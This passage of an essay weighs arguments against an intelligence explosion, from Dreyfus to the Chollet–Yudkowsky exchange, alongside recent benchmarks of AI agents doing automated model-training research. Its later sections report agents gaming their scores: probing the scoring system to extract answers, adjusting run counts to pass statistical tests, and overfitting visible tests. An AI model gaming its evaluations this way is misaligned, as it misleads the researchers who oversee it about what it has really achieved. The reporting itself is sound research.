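3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Conclusion: nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person.

They define a complex system as one that obeys the laws of physics but behaves in ways too complicated for anyone to analyse with those laws. Turbulent flow is another example. They compare artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above the human level, to a perpetual motion machine, and say that overcoming the obstacle would take a bigger discovery than calculus. They don't think engineers can match even a crow's general intelligence.

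The first step is probably the weakest. Chess programs beat grandmasters without containing a model of any grandmaster's brain, and aeroplanes fly without emulating birds. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, but they need to rule out every possible route, including ones nobody has thought of.

The second step is also doubtful, because a program can behave like a system without predicting it. A weather simulation cannot predict the weather in Bergen three months from now, but it can produce a realistic day of Bergen weather. Similarly, a language model can hold a plausible conversation without predicting what any particular person would say. The book, which came out a few months before ChatGPT, has a section called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". The philosopher Ernie Lepore endorsed the book on the grounds that every dialogue is different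 and "the old patterns never work". Language models now converse fluently about most subjects, so the argument led to a wrong prediction about one of the book's own examples.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden also rejected talk of a singularity, but made a more modest claim. In a 2017 article for Project Syndicate, she called artificial general intelligence "still a pipe dream" because it was too difficult, but allowed that someone might achieve it one day. This forecast does not imply that machines could never have judgement. She was more absolute about care, and thought that if a machine told a lonely person it was sorry they were sad, the words would be "literally meaningless". She may be right, but a machine doesn't have to care about people to find a better way of training a neural network.

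### Practical wisdom as something to engineer

Dreyfus and Fjelland treat judgement as something that comes with a whole way of life. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, instead divide practical wisdom into parts that researchers can study separately and people can develop through training. They emphasise two: broad knowledge and skill, and an awareness of one's own limits that helps one choose a sensible strategy. A person can have more of either in one field than in another, and a tennis player might even be wiser in using her forehand than her backhand.

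The argument begins with a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The network that helped drive an Uber test car had learned from more images and videos than a human driver could see in a lifetime. When a woman crossed the road with her bicycle, the software tried several times to classify her, never identified her as a pedestrian, and did not try to avoid her. The employee supervising the car had mostly been looking at her phone. More data might have helped the car recognise the woman, but a driver who knew their own limits would have braked simply because they could not tell what was in the road.

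Karlan and Allen are mainly interested in people who make decisions with the help of AI, and they are sceptical that general AI is near. But they want engineers to build as much wise design as possible into the machines, and their account doesn't require a machine to have had a childhood. The philosopher Jason Swartwood objects that researchers can't measure the parts of wisdom without first saying what counts as success. Karlan and Allen answer that wisdom, as they use the word, is just its parts. This seems too quick, because someone still has to decide which parts to include, and Hasselberger and Lott would insist on including knowledge of what is worth doing. Still, splitting wisdom into parts lets researchers test some of them in machines.

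### Humanity's First Exam

Judgement depends partly on seeing what is in front of you. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, tests this with questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team started only with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right. They added three close variants of each, making 544 questions in 136 families. Eighteen models then answered every question six times.

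The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers and no mistakes. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Even occasional mistakes lower this score sharply. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, there is only a one in three chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct.

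The four people who tried each of the original questions got 90.8% right on average, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. Nobody tested whether people could give sixteen correct answers in a row. The results therefore show that models are less consistent than their usual scores suggest, but they don't show that models are less consistent than people.

People and models did differ in which questions were hardest for them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for about 73% of the models' wrong answers, and many of these involved misjudging a position or miscounting objects. People found the visual questions easiest and did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Extra reasoning also helped the models much less on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical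 and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

Dreyfus might have expected this pattern, since people learn to see by moving around and handling things, long before they can do logic. But vision is improving quickly in models that have no body. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% for consistency on visual questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. The researchers finished writing the questions before any of these four models came out. However, they used answers from some of the models they tested to decide which questions to keep, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

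The exam provides less evidence about practical judgement as a whole, because almost every question has a settled answer and only 16 of the 544 are about common sense and everyday physics. The more relevant mistakes are the 8% of wrong answers in which the model gave the textbook answer to a familiar puzzle whose key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. Kant would have called this a lack of judgement, since the model applied a rule it had learned to a case where the rule no longer held.

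The results on self-awareness are harder to interpret. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues did not record how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so these figures don't show which models' expressions of doubt best predicted their errors.

### Learning a board game by playing it

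Dreyfus thought that know-how came from practice, so another useful test is whether a model gets better at something by doing it. The research group Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Players explore a wilderness, mostly by playing cards, and can achieve up to 21 objectives in the part that Epoch AI uses. An experienced player takes two to four hours per game. In the standard test, a model plays ten games and can take notes, and only the last two games count towards its score.

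Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports the first results. Even after 30 games, models showed no improvement and remained far below an expert who had achieved 20 objectives. Much of the problem was fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, random play took 3.5, and two of the best models took 2.1. The models also showed poor judgement in how they practised, trying very few kinds of deck even though they could use most of their games to experiment.

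Epoch AI also gave the models all the advice one experienced player could think of. The advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which supports Dreyfus's view that experts can't pass on their skill by describing it. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and gave step-by-step instructions, helped more.

By October, however, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen. Epoch AI banned the card, much as the Traveller organisers had changed their rules after Eurisko won. The best human player had used the same card, so finding it was hardly a sign of poor judgement. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a page with results up to early December 2026, reports that leading models now score higher on average than the median of the 13 people who completed the study, and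 occasionally match the best of them.

Those scores could reflect greater ability from the start rather than learning. To separate the two, Epoch AI compares a model's best score after ten games with its best score when it is allowed only two. In July, the difference between these scores was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Longer runs of 18 games added little, so the models seem to stop learning fairly early. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditor also thought the test's design held the models back, in which case they may be able to learn more than these results suggest.

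Models have improved at other unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to work out what to do by interacting with the game. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, but GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7%, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. It also completed levels in fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

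How the models learned Earthborne Rangers is also relevant to Dreyfus's argument, because their underlying networks do not change between games and they can remember earlier games only through notes and summaries. A model that improves has therefore recorded at least part of what it learned from practice. This shows that some know-how gained from practice can be recorded, though it doesn't prove that people could record everything they know.

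### Would the argument stop an intelligence explosion?

The evidence is strongest against the claim that data cannot capture know-how. AlphaGo counts against it, as Fjelland admits, and so do AI's fluent conversation and recent gains in vision. The claim that a computer has nothing but rules and data is out of date for agents that act and learn from the results. The claim that people get their judgement by living in the world may well be true. These tests don't contradict it, because it is about people and leaves open whether machines could acquire judgement in another way. The tests also provide little evidence about whether a machine can tell what is worth doing, since the researchers decided in advance what would count as success.

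Even if the whole argument were sound, it would rule out less than its defenders tend to suggest. It would rule out a machine with a humanlike mind, and probably Good's ultraintelligent machine, because Good required it to surpass people at every intellectual activity. But a system could still be extraordinarily good at designing AI while having poor practical judgement in everyday life. Chalmers's version of the argument for an explosion requires only a capacity that helps to create more of itself, and that capacity could be quite narrow.

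A critic would therefore have to show that AI research itself depends on having lived a human life. Some of it does. For example, having grieved helps someone judge whether a chatbot has answered a grieving person kindly. But people can supply such judgements by rating answers, and many research decisions don't require them. Choosing between two training methods takes experience of training runs, which ordinary life doesn't provide.

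Dreyfus's defenders could reply that a research field is a culture too. Polanyi argued that scientists can't learn to do experiments from textbooks alone and need instruction from someone who knows the trade. An AI system might likewise need a long apprenticeship among researchers before it could choose problems well, and some developers have begun to train models to judge research. An apprenticeship would delay an intelligence explosion, perhaps by years if the system could learn only from slow projects. But once one system had finished its apprenticeship, engineers could run as many copies of it as their computers allowed, whereas every human scientist has to be trained individually.

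## Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's reply

Dreyfus and his successors argued mostly about what a machine could know. François Chollet, who created the neural-network programming library Keras, used a similar idea to argue against the self-improvement loop. His essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* came out in November 2017, and his website now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He accepted that civilisation might eventually produce machines more intelligent than any one person. But he denied that such a machine could then far surpass people by redesigning itself, because what a mind can do depends on its surroundings as well as its brain.

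If that is right, a better brain does not automatically bring better judgement, and a redesigned machine might still need a lot of practice to choose well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He was trying to show that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an explosion, not to prove that one would happen.

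### Is intelligence always specialised?

Chollet wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

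Yudkowsky replied that this average includes every possible world, and that most possible worlds have no patterns to learn, while ours has many. He illustrated this with a biased coin. One program always predicts a 73 per cent chance of heads. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed program's prediction is exactly right. Laplace's rule soon comes close, predicting 74/102, or about 72.5 per cent, after 73 heads in 100 flips. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the fixed program is far off, while Laplace's rule predicts about 8 per cent after 100 flips. A person is more general still. Someone who saw heads, tails, tails repeated many times would predict each flip almost with certainty, whereas Laplace's rule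 would approach a one-in-three chance of heads on every flip.

So generality comes in degrees, and the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from having more of it than people do. However, Laplace's rule needs data from some flips before it can provide any information about a particular coin. Yudkowsky accepted that any general method needs some experience of a particular problem, but he objected to the leap from there to needing so much that progress slows a lot. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the delay would be small. A hundred coin flips take a few minutes and a hundred large training runs could take years, and neither writer estimated how much experience good research judgement requires.

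### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet next argued that many of the abilities people credit to brains come largely from upbringing and culture. Children who grow up without human company never acquire normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one small language and never learned to read. Today, people with extraordinarily high IQs do not take over the world or routinely solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable. Chollet inferred that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

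Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but it doesn't follow that humans could never walk on the Moon. He argued that all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster, so the gap between him and an average person is little evidence of what a very different mind could do.

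This refutes the argument from geniuses, but it doesn't show that brains matter more than culture. Humans reached the Moon with the help of centuries of written physics, and a human raised by chimpanzees would not have got there either. But culture isn't enough on its own, since psychologists who raised chimpanzees in their own homes never held a conversation with them. A mind apparently needs both a capable brain and a rich culture to learn from. AI systems already have access to much of human culture through the text they train on, so a better brain might help them far more than it would have helped a hunter-gatherer.

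The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone is rarely what makes individuals influential, citing the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. Such a population seems a better model of the threat Good described than one very clever person.

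### What AlphaGo Zero learned by itself

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, began by learning from a large collection of human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes how its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, played itself millions of times and beat the earlier versions. Yudkowsky emphasised that it far surpassed human players in just three days. No human could reinvent Go strategy alone and then defeat the masters, so he concluded that we can't infer the limits of machines from human limits. He saw no strong reason why a more general system, an "AGI Zero", couldn't surpass people at scientific investigation in the same way.

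AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that good judgement in a field must always come from that field's human tradition. But in one respect it fits Chollet's view well. The program learned to judge positions by interacting with an environment, and a game of Go, unlike most research, ends quickly with a clear winner. Yudkowsky pointed out that humanity also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens", but this took thousands of years.

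The most capable general systems have since developed more like the original AlphaGo. Language models first learn from an enormous body of human work, then practise on tasks. This suggests that civilisation's stored knowledge helps a great deal outside games, though it doesn't prove that a future system will need it.

### Could one machine outdo a civilisation?

Chollet argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI, because doing so takes billions of brains, along with their books, computers and institutions, over a very long time. He thought a superhuman AI would be no more able than an individual person to design something smarter than itself.

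Yudkowsky replied with the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum and were led by four chess masters. People evidently don't combine their brains very efficiently, he argued, partly because speech is slow. He saw no reason why a faster and larger mind, specialised in programming, couldn't likewise get more done than all the humans working on AI.

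Kasparov had learned from centuries of other people's chess, though, so his win shows that someone who has absorbed civilisation's knowledge can sometimes beat a large group, not that an individual can do without civilisation. A simpler objection to Chollet's comparison is that a company can copy an AI system. If a few thousand people can design a better AI, a few thousand copies of a system as capable as those people should be able to as well. Chollet would have to identify something the human team has that the copies would lack, which could be judgement, or could be chips and money.

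Chollet went further, claiming that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". This is hard to believe. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still used ordinary computers. He guessed that they might make progress fifty times faster, partly because they would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. If they kept doing the same work in the same order, they could gain that much only if thinking had originally taken up about 98 per cent of their time. That seems unlikely in a field where people wait days for training runs, so most of the gain would have to come from the smaller experiments. Choosing small experiments whose results will hold for large models takes research taste, so Yudkowsky's guess depends on the fast researchers having plenty of it.

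### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's last argument is that self-improving systems do not grow without limit in practice, even though better robots help to build better robots and a larger empire has more soldiers to conquer its neighbours. His main example is science. In an interview with Lex Fridman, published as AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he says that science uses exponentially more people and computing power but still makes steady, linear progress. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries. By his account, the ratings stay roughly flat over more than a century in physics, biology and medicine.

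Chollet explains this by imagining a device that measures its own acceleration and uses its engine to accelerate still more. In air, friction will limit it to some top speed, and if the air is removed, another limit will take over. Science meets friction too, he says, because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, they spend more time communicating, and the remaining experiments cost more now that the cheap ones are done.

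Yudkowsky thought a single glance at world GDP refuted the general claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially. It does, but the narrower claim that science advances linearly could still be true. If research spending doubles whenever the economy does, and each doubling is just enough to keep discoveries coming at the old rate, science advances linearly while the economy grows exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had not sped up recently, and blamed human bureaucracies and the need to educate every new person from scratch. Barak disagreed with Chollet here too, and thought science was accelerating because its results become tools for more science, as when quantum physics helped people build computers and computers then helped physicists.

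Expert ratings can't reliably settle this, because it is very hard to compare the significance of discoveries made a century apart. Chollet also suggests that society adjusts its spending to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. If so, the linear trend partly reflects how much people have chosen to spend, and it wouldn't limit a system that could obtain far more researchers cheaply.

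The three kinds of friction also don't apply equally to machines. Copies of an AI system don't need separate training, and they lose less time communicating. But expensive experiments are still expensive when an AI runs them, and choosing the right ones matters more as the expense grows.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has made a similar argument about present-day AI. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and to leave them the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. He also observes that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He is partly concerned that everybody uses similar models, so their ideas become more alike. This would be a greater problem for a thousand copies of one system, which might all overlook the same promising experiment.

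### One mind or many

Part of the dispute arises because the two sides mean different things by an intelligence explosion. Chollet mostly argued against the idea of a single machine that makes itself more intelligent in isolation, like a "brain in jar". Yudkowsky denied that he or any other major technical writer on the subject believed in such a thing. He said it mattered little whether the system was one agent or a hundred, provided it behaved coherently from the outside. Chollet agreed that a self-improving loop exists and said it had been running for a long time at the level of civilisation.

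If a company ran a hundred thousand copies of an AI system and together they designed its successor in a month, Yudkowsky could call this an intelligence explosion, and Chollet could call it civilisation improving its tools. They would still disagree about whether it could happen that fast, but that disagreement would not come from either of them believing that a lone mind does the work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. At present it is something like a whole laboratory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and says that a system able to design its own successor without people does not yet exist.

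In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with Chollet that intelligence is social but still expect an explosion. They regard language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions, each of which came from a new way of organising minds, not from better brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for instance, didn't understand how they served the wider economy, but the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.

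Their historical examples show that groups of minds can achieve what single minds can't, but not that the next group must include people or that it will improve slowly. Evans and colleagues also report that reasoning models stage debates between different points of view within their chains of thought, and that this accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. But one network produces all the voices in such a debate. If a society of thinkers can fit inside a single model, as Evans and colleagues suggest, that supports Yudkowsky's argument at least as much as Chollet's.

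They also use "explosion" more loosely than Good did. They say that the intelligence explosion is in a sense "already here", but don't estimate how fast it will go. They propose putting as much effort into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works, they argue, because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Such institutions could certainly catch some bad decisions. But a court with a foolish judge will still reach foolish verdicts, so the agents would need judgement of their own.

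### What Chollet says now

Chollet has come to expect generally intelligent machines much sooner than he once did. In 2017 he wrote that civilisation would develop superhuman AIs "collectively over centuries". By March 2026 he expected artificial general intelligence by about 2030, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of an interview.

His opinion of language models changed. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that he would change his mind about them if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new. That December, in a comment that Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, he credited OpenAI's o3 model with adapting to novel tasks. o3 had done well on a test that Chollet designed, the first in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3. He still thinks AI's success at programming owes a lot to computers being able to check the results. MEXC's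 *François Chollet*, a paraphrase of the March interview, reports that he expects slow progress in areas like essay writing, where training depends on costly human assessments.

He also now says he aims to build "general intelligence", which he once said did not exist. This only partly contradicts his earlier view, because he uses the phrase to mean the ability to learn new skills efficiently. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. But his company, Ndea, aims to build systems that keep improving without human engineers as the bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with his old claim that self-improvement has to involve civilisation as a whole. He has not withdrawn the essay, and he can believe general AI will arrive by 2030 without believing an intelligence explosion will follow.

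### Which of his arguments survive

Yudkowsky refutes Chollet's arguments from the "no free lunch" theorem and from human geniuses. Chollet's claim that an AI system can't design one better than itself also fails, because he inferred it from the limits of individual people, who can't copy themselves or read everything their civilisation has written.

Chollet's view that competence comes from contact with an environment holds up better. Even AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games. A new AI system may likewise need to see the results of many research decisions before anyone can trust it to make them. Chollet more recently said that understanding is "always self-built", a remark Willison also quotes. He was talking about how people learn, but the idea is much the same.

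Chollet's strongest argument is the one from bottlenecks, and other writers have developed it further. Lambert (2026), for example, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. Even Yudkowsky allows for a large bottleneck, since he guesses that researchers who think a thousand times faster would make progress only fifty times faster. But a fiftyfold speed-up would still fit half a century of AI research into one year. To rule out an explosion, Chollet would have to show that the slowest parts of the work keep the speed-up far below fiftyfold, and he can't infer from the history of physics how slow those parts are in AI research.

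## AI agents improving model training against a fixed score

Since early 2026, several groups have tested how much AI research a machine can do alone. They give an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) a small model to improve and a score for measuring whether each change helped. The agents have made a lot of progress, which suggests that not every step requires good judgement, since agents without it would otherwise soon get stuck. However, people made several important decisions before the agents started.

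### Karpathy's Autoresearch

The best-known example comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. In March 2026 he released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that lets an agent improve the training of a language model overnight. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training code, for example by making the model deeper or changing how fast it learns.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing.
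3. It reads one number, which measures how well the trained model predicts text it hasn't seen.
4. If the number has improved, it keeps the change and builds on it. If not, it goes back to the old code.

The score is "validation bits per byte", the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the unseen text, so lower is better. Models read text in fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Measuring per byte instead of per fragment lets the agent change the vocabulary and still compare scores fairly. The agent can also compare models of different sizes fairly, because each gets the same five minutes of training. It can run about a hundred experiments in a night.

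Most of the agent's changes fail. In one run, charted on the website Garry's List, it kept 15 of 83 changes, or 18%. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, just under 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. The agent tests each change only once, so it also keeps some that improved the score by luck. Two gains from an early run did not reappear in a later one, and one of those had come only from changing the random seed.

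Before any of this, Karpathy had chosen the metric, the five-minute budget and which files the agent could change. The agent may edit only the file that contains the model and its training procedure. It may not edit the file that prepares the data and calculates the score, because it could then raise its score by making the test easier. People are supposed to improve a third file, which contains instructions in plain English.

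Kahn points out that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. For the agent to improve itself, the gains would have to carry over to models as large as the one it runs on. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to try this by having swarms of agents tune small models and test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. He thinks agents can improve "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

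Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods were useless compared with a language model that can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested that claim on Autoresearch's own task. When the agents and the older methods had to choose from the same fixed set of options, the older methods consistently did better. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with the best models of early 2026. A hybrid of an older method and a language model did best, and it needed only a very small language model.

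The older methods use no knowledge of neural networks. Their success is good evidence that searching with a quick, reliable score requires little understanding of the options, at least when someone has already narrowed them down.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Autoresearch doesn't compare agents with people, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows that comparison. Contestants try to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of quality as efficiently as they can. In one version, they try to use the fewest training steps, mainly by changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model after each step.

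In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported on 153 attempts at this version by 18 models. Each agent had eight powerful GPUs and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap. The table gives the best result for some of the models.

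| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the figures are probably better than a typical run would produce. But luck can't explain the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

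No run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning techniques all resembled published ones, and most models found much the same ones. This surprised Prime Intellect, which couldn't tell whether the cause was the contest or a real limit of the models. People have occasionally done better, as when they invented the Muon optimizer for the speedrun. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, later adopted it.

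The models differed much more in how they tested their ideas. Weaker ones gave up on an idea after one disappointing run, or blamed the idea when their own code was at fault. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments three times, and ran eight repeats only when they expected the extra runs to be worthwhile. They also went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but useful together.

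Prime Intellect had told the agents how much results varied by chance, but its estimate was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of trusting the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the rankings. So research taste still matters when the score is fixed, because someone has to decide which experiments to recheck. TasteVal, a test of how well models choose experiments, tries to separate this taste from coding skill, which the speedrun can't do.

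The agents in an older set of speedrun logs were much worse at reading their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight runs. Only 16% of the changes that agents took for improvements had beaten the best result so far, but the agents built on 91% of them. Building on a change that isn't the best can be a sensible way to explore, but mistaking it for the best can't help. When agents optimised chip designs, 29% of the results they took for improvements were actually improvements, as were 20% of those they took for failures, so their judgements were only slightly informative.

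Prime Intellect required eight training runs for each record, and their average had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce only about one time in a thousand. Agents in earlier experiments had exploited looser rules, for instance by adjusting the number of runs until the results passed the statistical test.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Even with careful rules, a score expressed as a share of the human record is hard to interpret. One problem is that the models' training data may have been contaminated with the winning ideas, either from the contest's public code or from the research papers it drew on. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model has already learned, so an agent that closes most of the gap may be reproducing part of the answer from its training data. This would also help explain why the agents' methods looked so familiar.

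The other problem is survivorship bias, because the contest's public history contains the changes that worked but not the ones people tried and abandoned. Nobody knows how many hours of human work the 690 steps represent, so nobody can calculate how much work Fable 5 would have saved. Early AI successes are also hard to assess. By March 2026, the history of the timed version of the speedrun credited four of its 77 records to an AI agent working with a person, but it didn't include the failed attempts or show how much the person had contributed. Prime Intellect has published its agents' full logs, including failures, but people's failed attempts are still missing from the contest's history.

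Results also depend on the ideas agents start with. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment from May in which two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and could see other contestants' proposals. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990. Three months later a newer model in the same series, Opus 4.8, got only to 3,018 without the internet. The experiments differed in other ways, but the agents in May probably owed part of their success to ideas people had already posted. Prime Intellect also cites a separate test by a company called Intology, in which agents working offline for under three days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

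### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a research problem with more obvious practical importance. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To study this, researchers use a weak model as the teacher and a strong model as the student, and try to make the student much better than its teacher. They measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

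(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97. The copies' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

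The result was impressive, but the contest wasn't equal. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would spend 112 hours, and these two were tuning known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see each score, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Results on new kinds of data are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding worse.

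People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. But the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps than when the agents were free to try a small experiment first.

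### Exploiting the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the maths data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it and ignore the teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score went up.

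None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Eurisko's rule H59, which took credit for other rules' discoveries, was an early example of the same problem.

In an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried to measure how common such false gains are. Their agents could see one set of tests while optimising code, but not a second, more realistic set. The visible score rose but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of optimisations of GPU programs and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems. These figures include accidental overfitting as well as deliberate cheating, but either would mislead a laboratory that looked only at the visible score.

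It may be possible to reduce this cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the software around the agents' language model was rewritten repeatedly, and a numerical grade determined which versions were kept. Later versions cheated less often on a separate set of GPU programming tasks, even though the grade had never measured cheating. That test was fairly small, with 38 combinations of task and setting, and it didn't show which rewrites had reduced the cheating.

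### Do the gains carry over?

A method that genuinely improves a small model may not help a large one. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, well below the best method's 0.97. Nobody has reported whether the best method would have done better on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that they used too crude a way of getting the larger model's opinions, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they were developed on.

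In a later experiment with better results, Anthropic asked agents to train faults such as deception and flattery out of models. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. So gains from automated research can carry over to somewhat larger models, as Karpathy's 20 changes also did. Neither test used a model close to the size of the largest ones.

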